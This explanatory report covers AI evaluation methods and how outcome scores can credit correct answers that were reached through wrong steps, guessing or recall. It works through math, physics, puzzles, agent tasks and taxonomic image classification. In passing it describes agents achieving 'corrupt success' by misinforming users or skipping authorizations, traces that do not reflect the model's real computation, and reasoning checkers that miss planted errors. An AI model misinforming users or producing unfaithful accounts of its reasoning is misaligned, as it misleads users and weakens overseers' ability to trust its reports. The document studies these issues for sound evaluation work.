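# Correct Outcomes That Hide Wrong Intermediate Reasoning in AI Evaluation

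## What an outcome score leaves out

Researchers evaluate an AI system by giving it tasks and scoring what it returns. Usually the score depends only on the end result, such as a final answer, a label for a picture, the state of a booking system after the task, or a choice between two responses. This kind of score is called an *outcome score*, and it is the standard way to compare language models. It gives full credit for a correct result even when the work leading to it contains mistakes.

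A small constructed problem shows how that can happen. A baker fills 7 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 20 rolls, and gives half of the remainder to a shelter. How many rolls does the shelter get? The answer is 18, because 7 × 8 = 56, 56 − 20 = 36, and 36 ÷ 2 = 18. Suppose a language model writes this instead:

1. 7 × 8 = 54
2. 54 − 20 = 36
3. 36 ÷ 2 = 18

Line 1 comes out two too low and line 2 adds an error of two in the other direction (54 − 20 is 34, not 36), so the mistakes cancel and the model answers 18. Outcome scoring compares 18 with the answer key and awards the point.

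A *process score* depends on whether the intermediate steps are correct. This solution scores one out of three if the evaluator counts correct steps, or zero if every step must be correct. A *gated score* gives credit only if the outcome is right and every checked step or condition is satisfied, so this solution gets no credit.

The three numbered lines are the *trace*, the written record of how the system reached its result. For an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by operating software, the trace consists of its actions and messages. A *step* is any part of the trace that someone can judge right or wrong by itself. The evaluator chooses how finely to divide the trace, and that choice can affect whether an error is visible. If the model had merged its first two lines into "7 × 8 − 20 = 36", the trace would contain no false statement. *Granularity* is how finely an evaluation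 checks the work, from one verdict on the whole task to a verdict on each step.

Graders also have to decide what counts as a wrong step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for the first step with a false statement, whether it misstates the question, gets the physics or mathematics wrong, or misreports an earlier step. Under their rules, a model may try an approach and drop it without penalty, as long as none of its statements are false. A plausible claim without proof also passes. A stricter grader would fail it and report a higher error rate on the same solutions.

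### The four possible cases

The outcome and the process can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The counts in the table come from Yeadon's team, who collected 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 physics questions. The questions are from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

| | No wrong step | At least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| **Right outcome** | Sound solution: 130 | Masked error: 24 |
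| **Wrong outcome** | Sound steps, wrong result: 0 | Ordinary failure: 83 |

The cases at issue are in the upper right cell. The outcome score counts them as correct, but each contains a wrong intermediate judgment, which this report calls a *masked error*. Many papers call such a case a "false positive".

The lower left cell is empty in this dataset, but such cases do occur elsewhere. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* describes a test that gives familiar logical operators unfamiliar names and asks models to evaluate chains of them. At one chain length, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers, all with verifiably correct reasoning. An outcome score underrates the model's reasoning in such cases, which is a different problem from masked errors and needs a different remedy.

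### What the rate divides by

The *masked-error rate* is the share of correct-outcome cases that contain at least one wrong intermediate judgment. For the physics solutions, it is 24 out of 154, or 16%. The same 24 solutions make up 10% of all 237 solutions and 22% of the 107 that contain an error. All three percentages are correct but use different denominators. The 16% measures how much of the credit went to flawed work, and the 22% measures how often an answer check misses a flawed solution. A reader who sees "22%" in one paper and "10%" in another could easily conclude that one model's reasoning is twice as bad, even though the two papers might have identical data.

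The numerator can also shrink if it includes only *load-bearing errors*, which are wrong steps that the final answer depends on. This excludes errors that the model abandoned or repaired, and those that were beside the point. Yeadon and colleagues found that only two of the 24 solutions had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. Counting only those two lowers the rate to about 1% of the correct answers.

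Denominators can also differ within one paper. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines *shortcut solutions*, which are correct answers that a model reaches by guessing, search or recall instead of the derivation the question was meant to test. The paper reports that shortcuts rise from 2.2% of all solutions on easy problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, including solutions with wrong answers in the total. It also reports that shortcuts make up between 8.2% and 44.1% of credited answers, depending on the model. Because the denominators differ, the two sets of figures are not comparable.

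GPT-4.1, an older model that the study included as a deliberately weak reference, shows how far apart the numbers can get. The study's panel of AI judges flagged 60.4% of its solutions as shortcuts. Among its correct answers the share was 44.1%. But it answered only about a tenth of the questions correctly, so shortcuts that actually earned credit were about 4% of everything it wrote. (A shortcut need not contain any false statement, either. A model that tries numbers until one fits may check each of them correctly, and a search for wrong steps would then find nothing.)

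Some evaluations divide the number of errors by the total number of steps, which makes errors look even rarer. If 100 correct solutions have ten steps each and 20 of them contain a single wrong step, the error rate per step is 2%, while the masked-error rate (the share of correct solutions that contain an error) is 20%.

### Two studies of the same puzzles

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because the solver must both understand a rule and produce a grid, the puzzles are suited to comparing process with outcome.

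*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports such a comparison. One model attempted 160 of the puzzles three times each, and a separate judge model read only the reasoning and scored whether it showed an understanding of the concept. The judge's verdict disagreed with the outcome score in 38% of the 480 evaluations. This figure includes both right answers from flawed reasoning and wrong answers despite sound understanding. Without a breakdown, the masked-error rate (the share of right answers that came from flawed reasoning) could be anywhere from zero, if every disagreement involved a wrong answer, to well above 38%, if every one involved a right answer.

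Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, published a breakdown of the rules models gave for their answers. They asked models for a rule as well as a grid, and sorted the rules by hand into three classes: those that captured the intended concept, those that fit the examples through an unintended pattern, and those that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent colour codes, sorting them by number, and returning the second smallest, which happened to give the right grid.

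OpenAI's o3 model received the puzzles both as text and as images. The shares below are of all 480 tasks, calculated from the separate percentages that Beger and colleagues give for correct and incorrect grids.

| o3, share of all tasks | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right grid, unintended or incorrect rule | 21% | 9% |
| Wrong grid, intended rule | 2% | 20% |
| Both together | 23% | 28% |

The pooled figures are close, but they come from nearly opposite situations. With text, o3 mostly got more credit than its rules deserved, while with images it often found the right rule but failed to draw the grid.

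The text result also depends on what counts as an error. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended concept, against roughly 7% for human participants. But Beger's team say they do not regard the unintended rules as incorrect, since those rules fit the examples. Only 6% of the correct grids came with a rule that was plainly wrong. So o3's masked-error rate on these puzzles is 27% if they are supposed to test a particular concept, or 6% if they are supposed to test only the ability to find some pattern that works.

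### Why evaluators use outcome scores anyway

Outcome scores are easy to compute automatically. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as simple, objective and comparable across models, but a weak proxy for the soundness of the process.

Checking reasoning takes much more work than checking an answer. In the shortcut study, checking an answer meant testing whether a number was within 5% of the reference value or whether two formulas were algebraically equivalent. To judge how the models had reached their answers, 21 experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, and their labels were then used to calibrate an automatic judge. *Checkers*, the people or systems that look for wrong steps, also disagree with one another far more than answer keys do. The physics solutions were reviewed once by physicists and once by language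 models debating each other. In the cases they shared, the two reviews agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether the solution contained an error.

The objectivity of an outcome score is limited because the score depends on a correct answer key. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon's team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that the team judged incorrect or unphysical. Still, a key only has to be corrected once, whereas checking reasoning requires someone to read every new trace.

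### Correct steps and faithful steps

People often confuse masked errors with a different problem, which is that a model's written steps may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it does reflect that computation, whether or not the steps are correct. A model might recall from its training data that the answer to the baker problem is 18, then write three lines of correct arithmetic that it didn't use to get the answer. That trace would be unfaithful even though every step is correct. A trace containing the two cancelling mistakes would be faithful if the model actually reached 18 that way.

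An evaluator can check whether a trace is correct by comparing it with the facts, but checking whether it is faithful requires interfering with the model or looking inside it. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's own train of thought and let the model continue. For the model to count as faithful, its reasoning and answer had to agree with each other, both with and without the inserted text, unless the model openly explained a change of mind. The inserted text also had to make some difference to the reasoning or the answer. Across twelve openly available models, 49.7% of outputs failed this test, mostly because the reasoning and answer were inconsistent.

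Han and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and faithfulness was weak and not statistically significant after they controlled for the model and the task. They acknowledge that their test uses behaviour as a proxy for faithfulness, since a full account would require interpreting everything that happens inside the network. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled".

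Masked errors concern only whether the steps in a trace are correct, not whether the model relied on them. People who learn from a trace with a wrong step pick up the mistake, and so do models trained on it.

### Where masked errors turn up

Researchers have measured masked errors in four main settings, and a "step" means something different in each.

In classification, the steps are the levels of a label hierarchy. A photo app might correctly name an anemone fish but fail to identify it as a vertebrate in the same picture. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) documents this pattern in models that answer questions about images. Comparing two measures reveals it. *Leaf accuracy* is the share of images given the correct most specific label, and *hierarchical consistent accuracy* (HCA) is the share labelled correctly at every level. The denominator again differs between papers. *The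 LLM Bottleneck* computes HCA over all test images, while *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) also reports it for only those images whose most specific label was right.

In mathematics and science questions, the steps form a derivation. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives a very simple example. A model computes x = −5 when the correct value is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x, so the final answer is still correct.

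An agent's intermediate steps are its actions and messages. Suppose an airline's customer-service agent moves a traveller to the flight she asked for but wrongly tells her that the airline charges a change fee. The booking is correct, so the task counts as a success. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent reaches the right end state but breaks a rule, skips an authorization or misinforms the user along the way.

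The fourth setting is the *generative reward model*, which compares responses by writing reasons and then a verdict. Developers use it to grade or train other models. It might pick the better of two draft replies to a customer but justify the choice by citing a refund deadline that appears in neither draft. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often choose the right response but give a flawed critique. The paper also found that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare on a set of 500 mathematics problems. It attributes this to the large number of possible solutions, which makes it hard to reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning.

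## When a correct answer is evidence of correct steps

How strongly a correct answer is evidence of correct steps depends on the chance that a model's reasoning is sound (*c*) and the chance that unsound reasoning still reaches the right answer (*g*). This assumes for now that sound reasoning always gives the right answer.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 questions with c = 0.3 and g = 0.2. It reasons soundly on 300 of them and gets all 300 right. Of the other 700, a fifth come out right anyway, which is 140. The outcome score credits 440 answers, and 140 of those (32%) are masked errors. In general:

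masked-error rate = (1 − c)g ÷ (c + (1 − c)g)

The top line is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer through unsound steps, and the bottom line is the share that reach it through any steps. The inputs in this table are invented, so the results are only illustrative.

| Invented case | c | g | Outcome score | Masked-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 92% | 2.2% |
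| Hard questions | 0.3 | 0.2 | 44% | 32% |
| Hard questions, answers hard to guess | 0.3 | 0.02 | 31% | 4.5% |
| Two-way choice | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% | 25% |

A high outcome score alone doesn't give much assurance that a model's steps are sound. The model in the last row scores 80%, but a quarter of that credit is for unsound work.

The number of masked errors per sound solution is g × (1 − c)/c. Lowering c from 0.9 to 0.3 multiplies this number by 21, while making answers ten times harder to guess divides it by only 10, so the third row still has a higher rate than the first.

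Masked errors should make up a larger share of correct answers on harder questions, where c is lower, and on questions with easily guessed answers, where g is higher. If g is 0, a correct answer proves that the reasoning was sound, but if g is 1, it is no evidence of sound reasoning, and the masked-error rate is 1 − c. On very hard questions, even a small g can make most correct answers masked errors. With c = 0.01 and g = 0.02, about two thirds of them are.

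### What pushes g above blind chance

A random guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, and once in a thousand attempts on the American competition AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999. Unsound reasoning is rarely a random guess, so its chance of reaching the correct answer, g, is often much higher than these rates, though a tempting wrong option can also push it lower.

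The number of options matters most when it is very small. A reward model that picks the better of two responses will be right about half the time even if its critique is worthless. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives this as the reason for the contrast it measured between preference tasks and mathematics. In mathematics, developers can delete multiple-choice items or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions, but they can't do either with a comparison of two responses. *ProxyThinker* (2025), a paper on models that reason about images, removed the multiple-choice items before testing models with repeated attempts, which left only 114 problems.

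Even on a two-way question, g can be far above one half if the wording gives away the answer. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) describes a logic test with questions such as whether Sally, who is a cat, is a vertebrate. The model should follow a chain of rules from cats to vertebrates. But only one sentence in each problem mentioned vertebrates, and whether it contained "not" settled the answer. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, predicted the true/false labels almost perfectly. To remove the cue, the researchers added decoy sentences such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate".

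A numerical answer is much easier to guess if the model knows its rough size. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) points out that a model that can narrow the answer to a window of w equally likely values has a 1/w chance of hitting it. A window of four values gives g = 0.25, even if the full range has a thousand. The paper treats this as a generous assumption, because the models it tested fell back on a few round numbers once they lost count. Guessing that way would make g high for questions with a round answer and close to zero for the rest.

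Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, describe a lucky guess in a reasoning trace. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, wrote at length about a competition problem without making progress. It then gave the correct answer, 80, but wrote in the trace that its reasoning did not support it. Bachmann's team think the model probably exploited the fact that such problems usually have integer answers.

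Some answers are hard to guess but easy to check. A model asked for the positive whole number x with x³ + x = 1,010 can try 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches 10. If the evaluator wanted a derivation and counts this search as unsound, g is close to 1. Ren and colleagues suspect that integers are easier to search for than formulas, which might explain why one of their hardest benchmarks had the fewest shortcuts.

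Memorised answers can also bring g close to 1, whatever the answer format. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suspected recall on two older mathematics benchmarks but could not tell it apart from ordinary competence without knowing what the model had trained on. New problems reduce the risk. For example, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) used problems from a Turkish olympiad held in May 2026, after every model in the study had been released.

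Finally, g includes mistakes that never reach the answer, either because another mistake cancels them (as in the baker problem) or because the answer doesn't depend on that step. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution in which a model calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still gave the correct final answer. A larger answer space does little to expose these mistakes.

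### Repeated attempts

Many evaluations let a model try each problem several times and give credit if at least one attempt is right. Researchers use this score, called pass@k or pass@N for k or N attempts, to find out what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it does reliably. The extra attempts also create more chances for unsound reasoning to reach a correct answer.

A model that can never solve a problem soundly may still reach the correct answer in 2% of attempts (g = 0.02). The chance that 256 independent attempts all fail is then 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so if one correct answer is enough, the model earns credit about 99% of the time. On average, about five of the 256 answers are correct, and all of these are masked errors.

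*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns about this effect and stops at 32 attempts. That helps, but the model in this example would still get credit 48% of the time. A large answer space doesn't fully prevent the problem either. Wen's team used up to 1,024 attempts on AIME, and with that many, random guessing among a thousand integers would succeed at least once about 64% of the time.

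Allowing more attempts per problem changes which problems a model gets credit for, but it doesn't make any single correct answer less trustworthy. For example, a benchmark might have 50 problems that a model solves soundly 90% of the time and 50 that it never solves soundly, all with g = 0.02. With one attempt per problem, the model gets about 46 right, and 2.4% of those are masked errors. With 256 attempts per problem, it gets credit for nearly all 100, including about 50 that it never solves soundly.

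Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a real test with some of these features in *Beyond Pass@k*. The answers to a set of probability problems took only 30 different values, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 100% with 8,192 attempts at each problem. On a second set, chosen to differ from the problems used in training, the same model beat versions of itself that had been trained further, given enough attempts. But its score dropped sharply when Dragoi's team required at least 2.5% of the attempts on a problem to be right. Guessing would produce this drop, but so would sound solutions that the model rarely found.

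Someone has to look at the reasoning to separate the two. Wang and colleagues had annotators check solutions to 90 AIME problems and compared pass@N with *best-of-N*, in which a reward model picks one of the N attempts and only that attempt counts. Many more problems counted as solved under pass@N, but its masked-error rate was also much higher, so its lead shrank once the annotators removed the flawed solutions. The study did not include models that write long reasoning traces before answering, which are now standard.

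Bachmann and colleagues looked for guesses without grading the steps. They cut a correct trace at various points, let the model finish it 128 times from each cut, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. This success rate should rise along the way if the reasoning is making progress, so if it stays near zero until the very end, the model was probably guessing. On AIME 2024 problems that the models did not always solve, this late jump appeared in 20% of correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% from the 7B version, and none from Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model. Discarding such traces on AIME 2025 substantially lowered the pass@k scores of the two Qwen2.5 models.

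The method could misclassify a difficult last step as a guess. In one of the paper's examples, the success rate jumped near the end because of a simple calculation that the model usually got wrong.

There is also evidence that c is often above zero on problems that a model rarely gets right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes a check on AIME 2024. The researchers first asked a model for answers without any reasoning and dropped the problems it could guess, which left 18 of 30. They then read every trace with a correct answer on the hardest problems, where average accuracy was below 5%. The base model (the version before reinforcement learning) had answered seven of these correctly at least once. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one trace with correct reasoning, so the model was not merely guessing on most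 of these problems. But the sample is very small, and even when a problem has one sound trace, most of its other correct answers could still be masked errors.

Wen and colleagues tried to screen out lucky answers at scale by having a language model check the reasoning. Under their score, *CoT-Pass@K*, a problem counts as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and reasoning that the checker approves. The gap between this score and ordinary pass@k would reflect luck if the checkers were reliable. Taşaltı and colleagues found that it averaged 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. But a small gap is weak evidence that the reasoning was sound, because they also found that the checkers approved solutions with a deliberately inserted wrong number about as often as unaltered ones.

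### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats c and g as fixed numbers, but both vary from problem to problem. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are easy (c = 0.9) and half are hard (c = 0.1), while half are guessable (g = 0.5) and half are not (g = 0.02). The masked-error rate is 6% if the easy problems are the guessable ones and 31% if the hard problems are. Putting the averages of c and g into the formula gives 21% in both cases, because the averages are the same.

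This also matters for repeated attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains that each problem has its own chance of success on a single attempt, and that pass@k averages the results over all problems. The 99% figure above is for one problem with g = 0.02. If 0.02 is instead the average over many problems that the model can't solve soundly, half with g = 0.04 and half with g = 0, then the model earns credit on only about half of them with 256 attempts at each.

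Sound reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues allow for this by adding α, the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer. The share of attempts that are both sound and correct then falls from c to αc. With c = 0.3, g = 0.2 and α = 0.9, the masked-error rate rises from 32% to 34%, so the effect is small unless sound reasoning often ends in a wrong answer.

Whether a slip lowers α or c depends on the grader. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that some traces were correct except for an arithmetic mistake. When the researchers passed the models' equations to a calculator, the score of Google's PaLM 540B on grade-school word problems rose from 56.9% to 58.6%, and that of the weaker LaMDA 137B rose from 14.3% to 17.8%. Without the calculator, a grader who judges only the method would call these traces sound reasoning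 with a wrong answer, which lowers α, while a grader who checks every line would call them unsound, which lowers c.

The last simplification is to treat reasoning as either sound or unsound. Under a strict rule, one false statement makes the whole trace unsound, so longer traces are more likely to be judged unsound. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being correct, a 20-step trace has an 82% chance of containing no errors, but a 100-step trace has only a 37% chance. Many of these isolated errors will be harmless, so a strict rule tends to lower c and raise g.

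The physics solutions that Yeadon's team reviewed show how large this effect can be. If any false statement makes a solution unsound, c is 0.55 and g is 0.22. If a solution with a right answer counts as unsound only when its argument has a substantive failure, and all solutions with wrong answers still count as unsound, c rises to 0.64 and g falls to 0.02. These changes lower the masked-error rate from 16% to about 1%.

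## Classification hierarchies: right at one level, wrong at another

How often a correct answer hides an error depends partly on how strictly someone judges the steps. Classification leaves less room for argument, because a label hierarchy comes with a correct answer at every level. For a photo of an anemone fish, the correct path might be:

animal → vertebrate → fish → spiny-finned fish → anemone fish

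The most specific label is the *leaf*, and the labels above it are its *ancestors*. An evaluator who has the full path from the top ancestor to the leaf can check every level automatically.

Many evaluations check only one level of the hierarchy, which can hide an error at another. For a photo of an anemone fish, an evaluation that checks only for "fish" gives credit to a system that then calls the animal a lionfish, while one that checks only the most specific label gives full marks for "anemone fish" even if the system also chose "invertebrate".

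### Three answers to one photo

Suppose three systems each answer one question per level. System A is wrong only at level 2, where it chooses "invertebrate". System B is right until the leaf, where it chooses "lionfish" (another spiny-finned fish). System C answers "animal", "vertebrate" and "fish", then declines to be more specific.

| Measure | A: one wrong ancestor | B: wrong leaf | C: stops at "fish" |
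|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HCA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level-wise accuracy, levels 1 to 5 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Share of levels correct | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hierarchical precision | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hierarchical recall | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| First wrong level | 2 | 5 | none |

*Level-wise accuracy* is the share of images labelled correctly at a given level. Leaf accuracy is its value at the last level, while hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA) requires every level to be correct. Let a(i, j) equal 1 if the system labels image i correctly at level j, and 0 otherwise. With N images and L levels:

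leaf accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ a(i, L)

HCA = (1/N) × Σᵢ [a(i, 1) × a(i, 2) × … × a(i, L)]

One wrong level makes the whole product zero, so HCA is a gated score.

*Hierarchical precision* and *hierarchical recall* give partial credit. Both use the most specific label that the system commits to and that label's ancestors in the hierarchy. Precision is the share of these labels that lie on the true path, and recall is the share of the true path that they cover. System A gets full marks on both because the measures take the correct ancestors of "anemone fish" from the hierarchy and do not use A's own answer at level 2.

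Partial credit can also make a weak result look strong. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-Box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (Xie, Lesperance and Taylor, 2026) describes a system that uses OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to classify photos of rare arthropods. The system stops at the first taxonomic level where its confidence is too low. It named a species for only 55 of 950 photos, and fewer than half of those names were right. Hierarchical precision at the species level was still 0.85, because the wrong species shared most of their higher taxonomic groups with the right ones.

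### Right species, wrong family

Tan and colleagues measured how often vision models behave like System A. They wrote roughly a million four-choice questions, using six taxonomies from four image collections. Each question asks for a picture's label at one level of a taxonomy, and all four options come from that level. To make the questions hard, the researchers used as wrong options the three incorrect labels that scored highest on SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image.

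An image can count towards HCA only if its leaf is right. HCA divided by leaf accuracy is therefore the share of correct leaves whose ancestors are all correct too, and the masked-error rate is:

masked-error rate = 1 − HCA ÷ leaf accuracy

The rates below follow from the scores that Tan's team published. Qwen3-VL-32B is an openly available model from 2025.

| Taxonomy | Levels | GPT-4o leaf accuracy | GPT-4o HCA | GPT-4o masked-error rate | Qwen3-VL-32B masked-error rate |
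|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 4 | 87% | 82% | 6% | 15% |
| Animals (ImageNet) | up to 11 | 86% | 68% | 21% | 24% |
| Animals (iNaturalist) | 6 | 64% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 4 | 96% | 56% | 42% | 49% |
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 6 | 63% | 36% | 44% | 55% |
| Artifacts (ImageNet) | up to 7 | 86% | 28% | 68% | 70% |

So when GPT-4o picked the right plant species, it got at least one ancestor wrong 44% of the time.

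This can happen even if the model isn't bad at any particular level. If its answers at the five levels above the species were independent and each 89% accurate, all five would be right only 56% of the time. Tan's team suggest that the bird figure is low because the bird taxonomy has only four levels. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because the food taxonomy also has four levels and its rate is 42%.

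Some of the correct species will be lucky guesses, because each question has only four options. If GPT-4o either knows a plant species or picks an option at random, its 63% accuracy would consist of about 51 points of knowledge and 12 points of luck. Images with the right species but a wrong ancestor make up 27 of the 63 points, so luck could explain fewer than half of them, even if every lucky guess came with a wrong ancestor.

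A second test with easier questions supports the same conclusion. Tan's team replaced the lookalike options with random ones, which raised the leaf accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plants from 42% to 94%. Accuracy that high leaves very little room for guessing, but the masked-error rate was still 25%, down from 58%.

A model with very high leaf accuracy can still have a high masked-error rate. BioCLIP 2, a specialist model that matches pictures of organisms to their names, chose the right plant species 95% of the time, but its masked-error rate was 60%.

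These models are all older than the current frontier, so the rates are better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is now. In one comparison across generations, the masked-error rate on plants was only slightly lower in the newer model, at 55% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 58% for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Where the ancestors get lost

A vision model of this kind has three parts. An encoder turns the picture into numbers, a projector converts those numbers into a form a language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. Tan and colleagues tried to find which part caused the wrong ancestors.

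They started with the picture. They took the internal representation of each image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B at three points: after the encoder, after the projector, and at the last layer of the language model. At each point they trained simple linear classifiers, one per level, to predict the labels. These classifiers beat the model's own answers on both leaf accuracy and HCA, and they did about equally well at all three points. The information needed for better answers was therefore still present at the end of the model. (The comparison does favour the classifiers, which had trained on labelled examples from the same taxonomy.)

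Next they removed the picture and gave the model the name of the leaf. A typical question named the anemone fish and asked for its class. Because the leaf was given, any error had to be in an ancestor. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the whole path right for only 64% of birds and 64% of plants. The larger 72B version did so for 93% and 88%.

Linear classifiers also did far better on the leaf names, and in the deeper layers of the 7B model they recovered nearly the whole plant path from the representation of the name alone. Tan's team conclude that the open models encode the hierarchy but fail to use it when they answer, and that the language model is the bottleneck.

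Better prompts did not fix this. Adding worked examples to the text questions made no difference. Putting the complete bird taxonomy into the prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's HCA on text questions from 66% to 75%, which is still low for a task that now amounts to looking up the answer in the prompt. On image questions, the same addition lowered its HCA from 44% to 33%.

The diagnosis doesn't apply to GPT-4o. Given the species name as text, GPT-4o got the full path right for 97% of plants and 99% of birds. It evidently has the information about which family a plant belongs to, yet it often picks a different family when given the photo. Tan's team could not inspect the model's internals and left the cause open.

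### Inconsistent answers or faulty reasoning?

HCA combines the answers to separate questions. When a model picks "anemone fish" in one question and "invertebrate" in another, nothing shows that it used "invertebrate" as a step towards the fish. The correct answer does not depend on the wrong ancestor, so one could fairly object that HCA measures inconsistency, not reasoning.

The objection is stronger when a classifier's probabilities are coherent. Suppose a classifier gives a 40% chance that a plane is a Boeing 737-800 and a 20% chance to each of three Airbus models. Its best guess for the model is the 737-800, but its best guess for the manufacturer is Airbus, at 60%. Both guesses are sensible, but they can't both be right. If the plane is a 737-800, the classifier has the correct leaf but the wrong ancestor.

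*H2EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026) presents a classifier that multiplies probabilities down the label tree, so a manufacturer's probability always equals the sum of its aircraft's probabilities. Even so, for about 7% of the aircraft photos in the test, the most probable label at some level conflicted with the most probable leaf.

Errors at higher levels can also appear in the same answer as the correct species, not just across separate questions. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* reports an experiment with a model trained to write out the entire taxonomic path for a plant photo in one answer, with no options to choose from. Among the answers with the right species, 21% contained a wrong ancestor.

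Giving a model the true species along with the photo reduced the share of the same cases with a wrong ancestor to 0.5%. So the trained model could name the correct ancestors for nearly every species. It made errors when it had to identify the species and its ancestors from the photo at the same time.

The same researchers used this result to build VL-Taxon, which first names the species and then uses that name to answer the question at each level. VL-Taxon is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training on plants only.

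| Taxonomy | Masked-error rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Masked-error rate, VL-Taxon |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 56% | 15% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 34% | 14% |
| Animals (iNaturalist) | 52% | 28% |

Since knowing the species helps so much, one could skip the questions about ancestors and have a program look up each species' family in a table. This removes every masked error of System A's kind, because a correct species has only one correct path above it.

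A program can detect these errors without an answer key. If the leaf is right and an ancestor is wrong, the labels form an impossible path, one that doesn't exist in the hierarchy. In *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Li, Gangireddy and colleagues (2025) report the share of impossible paths separately from the share of fully correct ones. They adapted CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to text labels, to a bird taxonomy with three levels. Its labels were right 72% of the time, averaged over the three levels, but the full path was right for only 50% of the photos. Another 22% had impossible paths. The remaining 28% had possible but wrong paths, which always end in the wrong species.

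The lookup does not help with those 28%. It can also introduce errors, because a system that correctly recognises a mammal but takes it for an iguana would report a reptile. Many people ask only the coarse question. Someone who sorts photos by plant family will get wrong answers from a model that could have named the species, so HCA measures a real defect even where it is weak evidence about reasoning.

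The answer key may also be wrong. Tan and colleagues found that WordNet, the dictionary database behind ImageNet's hierarchy, listed the indigo bunting under finches, although it belongs to the cardinal family. They also found "instrument" and "musical instrument" listed as alternatives, although the first includes the second. They corrected or removed such cases with the help of GPT-4o and Wikipedia.

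Some problems remained after this cleaning, and the VL-Taxon paper excludes the ImageNet taxonomies entirely. In its example, the options for a photo of a desktop computer include "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", but the key accepts only "machine".

When GPT-4o was given the exact name of an object in text, it got the full path right only 42% of the time for artifacts, compared with 97% or more in the three biological taxonomies. This gap is probably due largely to vague artifact categories, so the 68% masked-error rate for artifacts is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o was actually wrong. The rates for birds, wild animals and plants, which range from 6% to 44%, are based on much clearer categories.

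### Right category, wrong member

A coarse score can hide a wrong fine label, as in System B's answer. Some models make both kinds of mistake on the same set of pictures. In *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on BREEDS, a group of ImageNet subsets with two levels of labels. On one subset, with 13 coarse and 130 fine classes, CLIP got both levels right for only about half of the pictures. It got many of the others right at one level and wrong at the other.

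Park's team think a model can be right at one level and wrong at another because it uses different parts of the picture for different questions. For a picture of a monitor, CLIP gave the correct coarse label, "equipment", but the fine label "miniskirt". Another classifier correctly identified a feather boa in a photo that also contained a bicycle, but gave the coarse label "motor vehicle" because it had focused on the bicycle. Errors like this make it hard to tell whether a model mislabeled the intended object or labeled a different one.

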